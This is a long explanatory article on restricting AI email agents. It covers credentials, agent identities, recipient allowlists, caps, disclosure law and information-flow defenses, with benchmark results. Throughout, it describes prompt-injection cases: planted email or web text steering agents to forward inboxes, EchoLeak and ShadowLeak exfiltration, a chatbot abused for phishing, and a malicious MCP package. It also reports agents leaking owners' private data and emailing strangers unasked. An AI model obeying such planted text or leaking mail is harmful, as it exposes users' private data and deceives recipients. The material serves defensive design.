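A developer can narrow this access from outside Gmail by having the host keep the credential and give the model only one tool, which creates drafts. The model then can't send a message unless it can reach the credential through another tool, such as one that runs code on the same machine. Nylas, which sells developers a common interface to many mail services, recommends that such an assistant be able only to create drafts, and it lets customers set that limit on the agent's credential. For a Gmail account,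 Nylas itself would still need a Google scope that includes sending. The customer would be trusting Nylas instead of the agent, which is probably an improvement, but one more company would be able to send mail from the account.

The manager can't use these scopes on either service to limit the assistant to recent mail or keep it out of a personnel folder. The host has to impose those limits too.

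### Agents with identities of their own

Until recently, giving an agent its own mailbox meant creating an ordinary employee account and handing over the password. Microsoft now offers an "agent user", a user account that the company directory marks as belonging to an agent. Microsoft added it because an ordinary application identity can't have a mailbox or join a Teams chat as a participant.

Microsoft's agent user account has no password or passkey and can sign in only through its parent agent identity. The agent therefore has no password to paste into an email, and a person can't sign in to the account as if it were their own. The account also can't hold privileged administrator roles. If an administrator deletes the parent identity, Microsoft deletes the agent user too. According to Microsoft, the deleted agent's resources remain available for 30 days, so revoking an agent doesn't immediately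 delete the mail it has collected.

In *Autopilots*, a practitioner's account of building one of these agents, Baeke (2026) describes DocHelper, which summarizes documents people email to it. Publishing DocHelper created a list of requested permissions. An administrator had to approve them and choose who could "hire" the agent. The person who hired it named it and became its manager, responsible for deciding which sites and groups it could see. The administrator thus decides which operations the agent may perform, while the manager, who is closer to the work, decides which data it may use.

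All agents of one kind share a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, so an administrator can block every copy or withdraw a permission from all of them at once. A permission the administrator grants too freely also reaches every copy. In October 2026, *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) reported that Microsoft would add a setting, on by default, that lets ordinary users create blueprints. A blueprint can only request permissions, so these users could not approve their own requests.

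Agents with mailboxes were still a preview product that October. Baeke also notes that the no-code version keeps one shared memory for everyone the agent works with. The agent could therefore repeat to one colleague what another told it in confidence, even if it sent every message from the right account to a permitted recipient.

Agents are getting their own identities faster than they are getting mailboxes. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing them, since May, when it launched. Microsoft is extending agent identities to products from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Most of these agents may never have a mailbox, since the agent user is optional. A separate identity still lets a security team restrict an agent without locking out the employee who uses it.

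Official standards are less far along. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project. They want access systems to tell agents from people and to link each agent to the user it acts for. They consider existing standards for this, including OAuth, which already authorizes agents' access in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. They also ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

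The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments but is still asking for more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project's name now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". In September 2026, NIST finalized separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The agent project covers agents inside a company and leaves unknown outside agents for later, so it will not soon help the accountant judge an email from a stranger's agent.

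The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a top ten list of security risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes both identity and privilege abuse and tool misuse. Giving an agent a separate account helps with identity and privilege abuse by making it clear which agent acted. It does less about tool misuse, because an agent can misuse a tool from its own account. Surapani and colleagues note that proving which agent sent a request does not establish that a person authorized that particular action.

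### When borrowing an account makes sense

A borrowed account has advantages. The accountant already knows the manager's address, and a reply from it stays in the same thread. The manager can find the message in the sent folder and pick up the conversation. The agent can use the manager's calendar and files without anyone sharing them. It also doesn't need a new account, whereas Baeke had to assign an expensive class of Microsoft license before agent accounts became available, and each hired agent took up a seat.

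Those advantages matter most when a person reads each message before it goes out. For the accountant's purposes, the manager is then the sender, and an agent without permission to send can work inside the manager's account at fairly low risk to other people.

Sending from the manager's account is harder to justify when the agent sends on its own. Messages the manager has not seen then go out under the manager's name, and anyone investigating a mistake has to work out which messages in the sent folder were the agent's. Slack's bot tokens and Microsoft's agent accounts avoid this confusion and let a company withdraw the agent's access without affecting the manager's. A separate account is the better default for an agent that sends without review, even if some recipients take its messages less seriously.

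A company can also combine the two. Microsoft lets an agent read a user's mail on that user's behalf and send from the agent's own mailbox. The accountant would then receive the invoice total from the agent's address, so the message would not appear to come from the manager. However, the agent could still copy private text from the manager's mailbox into its message.

### Telling recipients that the sender is an AI

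In the European Union, the choice of account also has legal consequences. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. No notice is required where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet a separate duty to mark generated content in machine-readable form, but it did not propose extra time for the duty to inform people.

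An agent that writes to a stranger from its user's account could hardly rely on the exception to the duty to give notice, because the recipient sees a human name. If the user reads the agent's draft and sends it, the recipient is arguably dealing with the user, and the duty probably does not arise. Under Article 50, anyone who uses an AI to write published text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

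California's bot law took effect in 2019. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account on which all or substantially all activity is not the result of a person. That definition would cover an agent with its own account, but might not cover the same agent if it only occasionally posts from an account its owner mostly uses.

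A separate mailbox does not guarantee that recipients will know the sender is an AI either. Microsoft marks the account as an agent's in the company directory and shows its manager in the organization chart, but an outside accountant can see neither. The person who sets up the agent also chooses its name, and could give it a human one such as Anna. The message therefore needs a line identifying the sender as an AI. The line should also state whether a person checked the message and whom to contact if it is wrong, which the footer on the Meta agent's post did not. The host can add this text after the model finishes writing, so the model can't leave it out.

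## Limits on recipients, message format and volume

Sending scopes such as gmail.send and Mail.Send don't limit whom an agent writes to, what it attaches or how many messages it sends. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that narrower scopes would not solve this problem. A bank can offer a scope for transferring money, but not one for every combination of amount and recipient. Some values, such as a total the agent has yet to add up, don't exist when the user grants permission.

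A sending policy can check each message's addresses and format, and keep a running count, before anything reaches the mail service.

### One route to the mail service

Nylas publishes sample code for restricting an agent's email to approved recipients. The agent can reach the mail service only through a single function, which checks every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields against an approved list and refuses the whole message if any address is not on it. Checking only the "to" field would achieve little, because anyone in the "cc" or "bcc" field receives the same message.

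Nylas can also enforce some rules itself for the agent mailboxes it hosts. A customer can ban certain recipients, and Nylas then refuses to send any message addressed to them, even in the "bcc" field. Nylas can also cap how many messages a mailbox sends per day, but not per hour. These checks still work if the customer's own code has a bug. However, they don't take the task into account, and a ban applies to all of the customer's agents. They therefore suit permanent rules, and the customer's own code has to handle rules that depend on the task.

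### Who may receive a message

Nylas considers a recipient allowlist the most effective of these limits because it blocks any unapproved address, including one the model made up. Nylas says most agents in regular use need to reach only one or two domains, their own company's and a customer's.

A list of approved domains still allows a message to the wrong person at the right company. If a customer uses a public service such as Gmail, approving that domain approves everyone else who uses it. A list of exact addresses avoids both problems, but it also blocks legitimate messages to unlisted people, such as a colleague covering for an accountant on vacation. Nylas recommends first running the agent for at least 14 days in a mode that records each message without sending it. Someone then checks the recipients by hand, and the agent isn't ready if even one is wrong. The same trial can show how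 many legitimate messages the list would block.

A denylist allows every address that isn't on it. It is useful for blocking messages to people who have asked not to hear from the agent, and it rarely blocks anything useful. But it doesn't stop the agent from writing to invented addresses or to strangers who aren't yet on the list. After Rob Pike complained about the email from AI Village, a denylist could have prevented a second email to him, but it couldn't have kept other programmers from receiving a first one.

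For replies, the host can take the recipients from the conversation. In Nylas's design, the host fetches the original message and reads the sender's address from it, and the model writes only the body. Text inside an email then can't make the agent add a recipient. This rule blocks some ordinary requests, such as a customer's request to copy in a bookkeeper. It also doesn't stop the agent from sending private information to a stranger who asks for it, because the reply goes to the stranger. Ash, for example, gave other people's emails to the researcher who had asked for them.

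An agent that starts conversations needs a different limit. Mint Security's *Designing safe production AI agents via tool scoping* describes an agent that investigates how software vendors handle customer data. If a vendor's public documents don't answer a question, the agent emails the vendor's privacy or security team. The host ties the investigation to that vendor's domain with the first email, then blocks email to or from any other domain. Each run ends after one email is sent, so the agent can't send a series of follow-ups. A separate sub-agent browses the web and has no access to email.

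The first email is the weak point of this design, because if the host took the domain from a misleading web page, it would tie the whole investigation to the wrong organization. The company's purchasing records would be a safer source for the domain. The rule would also reject a genuine answer if the vendor replied from its parent company's domain or through an outside help desk.

### When a stranger supplies the address

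Many customer-service chatbots can email visitors a transcript of their chat. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), an article from the security company Intigriti, describes a chatbot that continued conversations by email but did not properly check who was writing. It sent a phishing email to another person from the support address of the company using it. Such a message looks as trustworthy as the company's other mail because it does come from the company (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*).

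The chatbot had permission to send a stranger's text to an address the stranger chose. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire expect most security teams to treat misuse of a transcript feature as a minor finding by itself, but the faulty identity check made this case serious. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards from companies over a few weekends for wider research on customer-service agents.

Sending a transcript only to the address on record for the signed-in customer is a better rule than an allowlist of all the company's customers. The target could well have been a customer, so that allowlist might not have helped. Heaton advises companies to ask their chatbot supplier how it verifies senders, because anyone can forge a "from" address. Visitors without an account would lose the emailed copy, but the website could let them download the transcript.

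Replies tied to a thread have the same weakness, because the sender of an incoming message supplies the addresses in it. This matters little when the reply contains only public information, such as opening hours. But before an agent discusses an account, the host should verify the sender and check the address against the stored record.

### Templates, attachments and links

A template limits harm only if the model can fill in very little. A transcript email, for example, has a fixed layout, but the middle can contain anything. For the invoice errand, the template could be "The total of the March invoices is" followed by an amount, and the host would accept only a number. The agent could still get the number wrong, but it couldn't invent an endorsement or promise anyone 24,000 francs. It also couldn't tell the accountant that two invoices were missing, which the accountant would want to know.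 Templates therefore work well for reminders and receipts but poorly for conversations.

A ban on attachments prevents the agent from sending a whole folder of invoices to an accountant who needs only the total. A ban on links reduces the risk that the agent will pass on a dangerous one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that summarizes a company report from the web and emails the summary to the chief executive. If an attacker controls the website, the agent can follow its plan exactly, write to the right person and still deliver the attacker's text.

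The ban has to cover bare web addresses too, because many mail programs make them clickable. The ban will also block meeting links and any invoice the accountant asks to see. Allowing links only to the company's own site, and files only from one folder, would avoid many of these refusals. These rules don't restrict the wording of a message, which requires a separate check.

### Duplicates and hourly caps

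An agent may send a message but never receive the confirmation. If it tries again, the recipient gets two copies. Nylas lets a program attach an idempotency key, a unique label for one request. If a request with the same key arrives within an hour, Nylas returns the first result and doesn't send the email again.

The sample code creates a new random key each time the agent calls the sending function, so if the model repeats its call, a second email goes out. The host should instead derive the key from the task and the recipients. If the model rewords the message on its second attempt, Nylas will report a conflict, because the key matches but the text doesn't. The host also needs its own record of what it has sent, since the protection lasts only an hour. These measures block deliberate second messages, such as a reminder or a correction, unless somebody starts a new task for them.

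A cap on volume limits the damage from a mistake that no other rule catches. Nylas suggests starting with 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox. The hourly figure gives a simple estimate of the worst case:

messages sent before anyone reacts ≤ hourly cap × hours until someone reacts

At 50 an hour, an agent that goes wrong for 90 minutes can send 50 × 1.5 = 75 messages.

The formula holds only if the host spaces the messages evenly. Nylas's sample code counts the messages sent in the past 60 minutes, so an agent could send 50 at once and another 50 an hour later, or 100 in 90 minutes. With this kind of counter, the formula should use the number of hours rounded up to the next whole number. Alternatively, the host can require 72 seconds between messages, which brings the total back to about 75.

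The owner can lower this number by reacting sooner or lowering the cap. Sebastian Heyneman's agent worked while he slept. Over eight hours, a cap of 50 an hour would allow 400 messages, but the daily cap would stop the agent at 200.

Counting messages can also understate how many people an agent reaches. The sample code counts an email with 40 hidden recipients as one message, so a host should count recipients instead. Any cap will sometimes block a legitimate burst of messages, such as a notice to 60 customers that their service is down.

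A low cap on the number of messages doesn't make each one less harmful. Jarvis needed very few emails to reveal its owner's Social Security number. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* proposes a damage score based on how sensitive the affected data is, how severe the action is, how far the effects spread and how hard they are to undo. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents with the same 20% attack success rate had damage scores that differed by a factor of 89. Harm can also build up over many messages that would each be acceptable alone. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

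### Four messages through one policy

The following policy combines several of these limits for the office manager's agent. The host fills in the task details, so the model can't add an approved address or choose a different thread.

```
check(message, task):
    people = message.to + message.cc + message.bcc

    if task.thread exists:
        allowed = verified addresses in task.thread
    else:
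        allowed = task.approved_addresses

    if people is empty:                               BLOCK
    if anyone in people is not in allowed:            BLOCK
    if already_sent(task.id, people):                 BLOCK
    if message has an attachment or a link:           HOLD for a person
    if recipients_past_hour + count(people) > 50:     BLOCK and alert the owner

    record(task.id, people)
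    SEND
```

The check ends at the first line that applies. For the March errand, the accountant's is the only approved address.

| Proposed message | Result | Reason | Was this the right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March total, to the accountant | Sent | It passes every rule | Yes, if the total is correct |
| The March total again, reworded after a lost confirmation | Blocked | The agent has already written to the accountant for this task | Yes |
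| The April total, to the accountant, with a hidden copy to an address from a supplier's email | Blocked | Nobody approved the second address | Yes |
| A reply to the accountant, who has asked for the invoices, with the files attached | Held | It has attachments | No, the manager would have wanted it sent |

The policy would allow the first message even if the total were wrong. The duplicate rule would then block a corrected email within the same task, so the manager would have to start a new task.

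The order of the last two lines also matters. The program records each message before sending it, so if it crashes between the two steps, the accountant gets nothing. If the order were reversed, a crash at that point could produce a duplicate. A missing invoice total is probably easier to fix than a duplicate, because the accountant will ask for it.

### Systems that set limits for each task

Under the policy above, someone must supply the approved addresses for every errand. Few developers seem to restrict their agents this closely. Of the 35 developers of agent products interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine described controlling both the data their agents could access and the tools they could use. Researchers have built systems that automate part of this work.

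In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how well narrow permissions prevent harmful actions when the permissions are already correct. The study covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and used five small, locally run models. After a model had read text containing a planted instruction, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted it under both broad permissions and permissions limited to the task. Harmful actions went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases under broad permissions, depending on the model, and in none under task permissions.

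The models were just as easy to mislead in both conditions, since the requests were identical. The narrow permissions blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests. But Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each scenario in advance, so we can't infer much from this result about how many legitimate requests a hastily written policy would block. Hagverdiyev also didn't check whether the agents finished their tasks correctly.

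Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the permissions. The rules cover a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so they can specify a recipient. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list calls for sending the user a Slack message summarizing recent emails, but one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The rules allow a Slack message to the user but no outgoing email, so the forwarding attempt fails.

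The language model revises the rules as the agent learns more, and a separate program checks whether each revision would allow anything new. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but any that add permissions need approval. In the tests, 6% of revisions needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading text with planted instructions. With every request for new permissions approved automatically, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. *Extending the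 Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that hostile text can lead the update process to loosen them. Requiring a person to approve new permissions addresses this loosening only if that person reads the requests carefully.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools the agent can use at each step. It sorts tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. If the agent proposes to read and send in the same step, the system allows only the reading and postpones the sending. A second model then judges each high-risk call from a short summary of the task's progress, without seeing the agent's reasoning.

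On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced attack success from 24.3% to 2.3% and raised task completion in the absence of attacks from 71.1% to 77.1%. A simpler defense, which chose the tools once at the start of each task, reduced attack success to 4.6% but lowered completion to 62.8%. AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and costs twice as much. In the Slack tasks, 12.7% of attacks still succeeded, mainly because one planted instruction only required the agent to open a web page, which AgenTRIM treated as harmless reading.

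**Causal gating** hides the sending tool until the agent needs it and a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested it with a simulated agent that obeys every planted instruction it has the tools to follow. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible. Gating stopped all the attacks, and the agent still completed every task. Seven commercial and open models also made no harmful calls under gating, but they made such calls in 25% of trials with a version that checked only whether a tool was needed.

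This protection depends on where the confirmation comes from. When planted text could mark a recipient as confirmed, attack success rose to 25%. With a poorly chosen setting, the system blocked half of the tasks that legitimately required a risky action. It also doesn't check arguments, so once the sending tool is available, the agent can enter a different address. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the benchmark themselves and have not yet tested the method on an independent one.

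PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose, sets the most exact limits. Each service that the agent uses determines from the user's request which calls to expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank allows a payment of $100 but stops one of $101. Services sign the data they return, so the agent can't alter the balance along the way. Any unexpected call triggers a question to the user.

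Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 100 ordinary tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient. PAuth stopped all 634. All 100 tasks ran without extra questions when the requests spelled out every detail, but only 71 did with the original wording. The other 29 requests were vague or referred to another document, as in a request to add a colleague to "the necessary channels". People often write to their assistants this way, so PAuth might ask many questions in an ordinary office. It also requires mail services and banks to change their systems and run a language model for each new task, which cost $0.002 to $0.038 in the tests.

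| System | What it limits | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tools and their arguments, including recipients | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | Completion about the same; 6% of rule changes need approval |
| AgenTRIM | Tools available at each step | 24.3% before, 2.3% after | Completion up from 71.1% to 77.1%; about 1.85 times as slow |
| Causal gating | When the sending tool appears | 100% before, 0% after | All tasks completed; half of those needing a risky action blocked if badly tuned |
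| PAuth | The exact call, including recipient and amount | None of 634 altered calls | 29 of 100 tasks prompted a question as originally worded |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the unprotected agents in the Progent and AgenTRIM tests failed at quite different rates, even though both tests used the same benchmark and the same model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones resist planted instructions better. Progent still reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, which was harder to mislead even without protection. For a company that wants to limit recipients now, rules on tool-call arguments are the most practical of these ideas, because the company's own code can enforce them without any change to the mail service.

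### Agents that have to write to strangers

A sales agent's job is to contact people it has never written to, so restricting it to known correspondents would block most of its work. For outreach, Nylas therefore suggests replacing the recipient restriction with volume caps and having a person approve the first message to each new domain.

An allowlist may still work for an agent that contacts strangers, because the list can include them. A salesperson could approve 500 prospects for a campaign and let the agent write only to them. The agent would still do the time-consuming work of drafting messages and answering questions, but it could not email an address it had guessed.

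Some agents have to find their own contacts, as Heyneman's did. The host could give these agents a separate, lower cap on new recipients, perhaps 20 a day, while allowing many more replies within existing threads. If someone reviews the new contacts every evening, a badly judged campaign would reach about 20 strangers before anyone notices. Mint Security's rule of one organization per session would also keep details of one negotiation from going to another company by mistake.

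These limits are far too tight for a business that wants to send 2,000 cold emails a day. But at that volume nobody is likely to read each message before it goes out, and much of the harm from any mistake falls on the recipients. Even a carefully approved list can't establish whether a stranger wants to hear from an agent. AI Village's agent found the correct address for Rob Pike, for example, but that didn't show that he wanted its email.

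## Stopping a message from carrying data it should not

A message can go to an approved address, in the right format and within every cap, and still contain something its recipient should never see. The accountant, for example, should receive the invoice total but not the company's salary list. To prevent such a leak, the host has to track what information went into a message and who may receive that information.

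### Three permissions that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider may have written, and a way to communicate externally. Each is reasonable to grant. The office manager's agent has to read the mailbox to find the invoices, the mailbox contains suppliers' emails, and the agent has to write to the accountant. But anyone who emails the manager can then include an instruction for the agent, which can read the manager's private mail and send it out.

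A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so an agent with access to one needs only a way to send data out to complete the trifecta. Willison points out that, besides email tools, any web request can carry data out, even one that only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such flaws between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed nearly all the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route that let data out. Users who connect tools from several vendors can't count on such fixes, because no single vendor controls the combination.

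Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. Newer models are much harder to mislead, but Gray Swan found that attackers given 15 attempts still succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. At that rate, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 mailboxes could steal data from about 20 of them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

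- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. A developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, or keep it away from private data. The developer could also let it read everything but send new email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. For the invoice errand, restricting what the agent sends is the only practical choice, because the invoices are private and written by outsiders.

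A developer can check this rule by looking at the agent's list of tools. But the rule is meant to prevent theft, and Meta acknowledges that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Shane Mac's finance agent posted his bank balance to his colleagues even though it probably satisfied the rule, since it handled private data and could post messages but had little reason to read text from strangers. The rule also treats all private data alike, so it doesn't distinguish the March total, which the accountant needs, from a supplier's bank details.

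### EchoLeak and postmark-mcp

In 2025, the firm Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outsider's email could make Copilot retrieve internal data and include it in a request that the outsider could observe. The employee who received the email didn't have to click on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" attack of this kind on an AI system in production.

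Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

Copilot did not need an email tool to send this data, so a recipient allowlist for email would not have helped. It had permission to read the company's content, and its work could trigger requests to outside servers. Few administrators would realize that those two permissions together let an assistant send data outside the company.

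Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent could visit an outside web address that contained data from the inbox. Because the visit came from the service's computers, a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might not have noticed it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. The threat analysis treats ShadowLeak as a demonstration, not as evidence that anyone lost data.

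In September 2025, someone stole email from agents' users without misleading a model. The thief, posing as Postmark, published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of code. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a company that delivers email for other companies' software. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the publisher had copied a legitimate package and added one line, which sent the publisher a blind copy of every email.

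Postmark says that the impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding this line in version 1.0.16. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17, so the package had a clean record for only two days. Koi Security, which discovered the theft, reported about 1,500 installations a week. That figure doesn't show how many people sent email with the package.

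Koi Security notes that the agent could not detect the extra recipient, because it received only confirmation that the email had been sent. A check on the model's tool call would also have missed the extra address, since the package added it later. An allowlist at the mail service would have caught it, because the full recipient list is available there. Companies could also have held back new versions of the package until someone had read the changes.

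### The data-flow rule

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email at all, an agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. To tell such a message from a legitimate one, the host can attach a data label to everything the agent reads. The label records where an item came from or who may see it. A message then takes the most restrictive label of everything that shaped it, and the host sends it only if every recipient has clearance for that label:

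label(message) ≤ clearance(recipient)

Here "≤" means "no more restrictive than". Suppose a company uses three levels: public (0), internal (1) and confidential (2). A message that draws on a public web page and a confidential file has the label max(0, 2) = 2, so a recipient cleared for level 1 can't receive it.

Levels are too crude for most offices, where the payroll clerk may see salaries but not legal files, and the lawyer the reverse. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a finer kind of label that lists the people who may read an item. If a message draws on several items, only people who are on every list may read it:

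readers(message) = readers(item 1) ∩ readers(item 2) ∩ …

The host sends the message only if all its recipients are in that set.

Suppose a recruiter emails the office manager to ask what the company pays. The manager asks the agent to summarize the email and the company's salary file, and the agent then tries to send the summary to the recruiter as a reply. The salary file's permitted readers are the manager and the payroll clerk. The email's are the manager and the recruiter, who received and wrote it. The summary's permitted readers are therefore:

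{manager, clerk} ∩ {manager, recruiter} = {manager}

The recruiter isn't in this set, so the host blocks the reply whether the agent followed an instruction hidden in the email or misunderstood the manager.

| Proposed message | What the agent has read | Permitted readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary, to the manager | File and email | Manager | Sent |
| The summary, to the recruiter | File and email | Manager | Blocked |
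| The summary, to the payroll clerk | File and email | Manager | Blocked, though the manager may want the clerk to have it |
| A thank-you note, to the recruiter | File and email | Manager | Blocked, though the note is harmless |
| A thank-you note, to the recruiter | Email only | Manager and recruiter | Sent |

The host cannot determine which parts of what the model read influenced the note, so it must treat all of them as influences and block the note, even though it is harmless. The manager can avoid this by having the agent answer the recruiter in a separate session, without opening the salary file there.

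Labels can also record who may have written something. Unlike the lists of permitted readers, these lists grow as data is combined, so anything that draws on the recruiter's email counts as partly the recruiter's words. Costa and colleagues use these labels in a further rule that forbids an agent to take a consequential action, such as sending an email, because of untrusted text. With only the rule about readers, an outsider could still cause the agent to send an unwanted email, but only to people cleared to read its contents.

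The data-flow rule would have blocked the EchoLeak request if Microsoft had applied it to web requests as well as messages, because the outside server had no clearance for internal data. The rule would not have been enough to stop postmark-mcp, because each email would have passed the check before the package added the extra recipient.

### How CaMeL, FIDES and SEAgent apply the rule

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but never reads the emails or files. It writes a program for the whole task in advance. If the manager had asked for the summary to go to the recruiter, the program might look like this:

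```
salaries = read_file("salaries")
email    = find_email(sender = "recruiter")
summary  = ask_reading_model("Summarize these", salaries, email)
send_email(to = email.sender, body = summary)
```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program one line at a time. The reading model processes the file and the email but has no tools. An instruction in the email might therefore distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

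*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call and these labels to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". In this example, a policy that applies the data-flow rule would deny the last line, because the recruiter is not permitted to read the summary.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time, as ordinary agents do. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, the host stores the data and shows the model only a name for it. The model can still pass the data to another tool, so if the manager asks it to post three emails to a colleague in Slack, for example, it can do so without reading them.

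When the model needs information from the hidden text, it can send a question to a separate model that has no tools and restrict the answer to yes or no. Such an answer can show whether an email contains a meeting request, but it leaves almost no room for an instruction from the email's author.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning that central rules determine who may do what, rather than each file's owner. SEAgent labels whole tools rather than individual pieces of data. Each label records, among other things, whether the tool returns personal data and how sensitive its use is. SEAgent also keeps a graph of how information has moved between agents and tools. One rule denies any use of the email tool if information may have reached it from a highly sensitive tool that returns personal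 data.

If the tool that opens the salary file had that label, SEAgent would block the reply to the recruiter. But it would also stop the agent from sending salary figures to the payroll clerk, because the rule doesn't depend on the recipient. Administrators can add conditions on recipients, such as an approved domain. They also have to anticipate every way data could leave, because SEAgent allows any tool call that no rule matches. For example, a rule that names only the email tool wouldn't stop the agent from sending the figures over Slack.

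### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the Progent and AgenTRIM results. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated environments. The tester pairs each task with each goal in the same environment, then records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo doesn't supply data labels, so researchers have to add their own.

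Costa and colleagues obtained these results with the model GPT-4o. The completion rates are for tasks without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

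The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues inspected by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. Before these exclusions, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three attacks for FIDES with label checks.

Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, FIDES 50%, and the ordinary agent with label checks 42%. The agent with label checks scored lowest because everything it read entered its conversation and restricted what it could do next. FIDES avoided much of this restriction by hiding text from the planning model. It did worse than the agent with label checks only on travel, where the rules permitted many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text mostly made the work harder.

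A better model recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and a current model would probably do even better. But some tasks fail by design. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the rules block most actions that an untrusted file could have influenced.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off.

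The policies added little protection in this test because CaMeL was already hard to attack without them. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the program written for the task would never include the tool the attacker needed. Garby and colleagues ran the other 47 pairs three times each, and with the model MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without policies resisted 138 of the 141 attacks. This is a good argument for removing unneeded tools before adding labels. Labels probably matter more for an agent that handles private mail, since almost every task involves both secrets and a way to send them.

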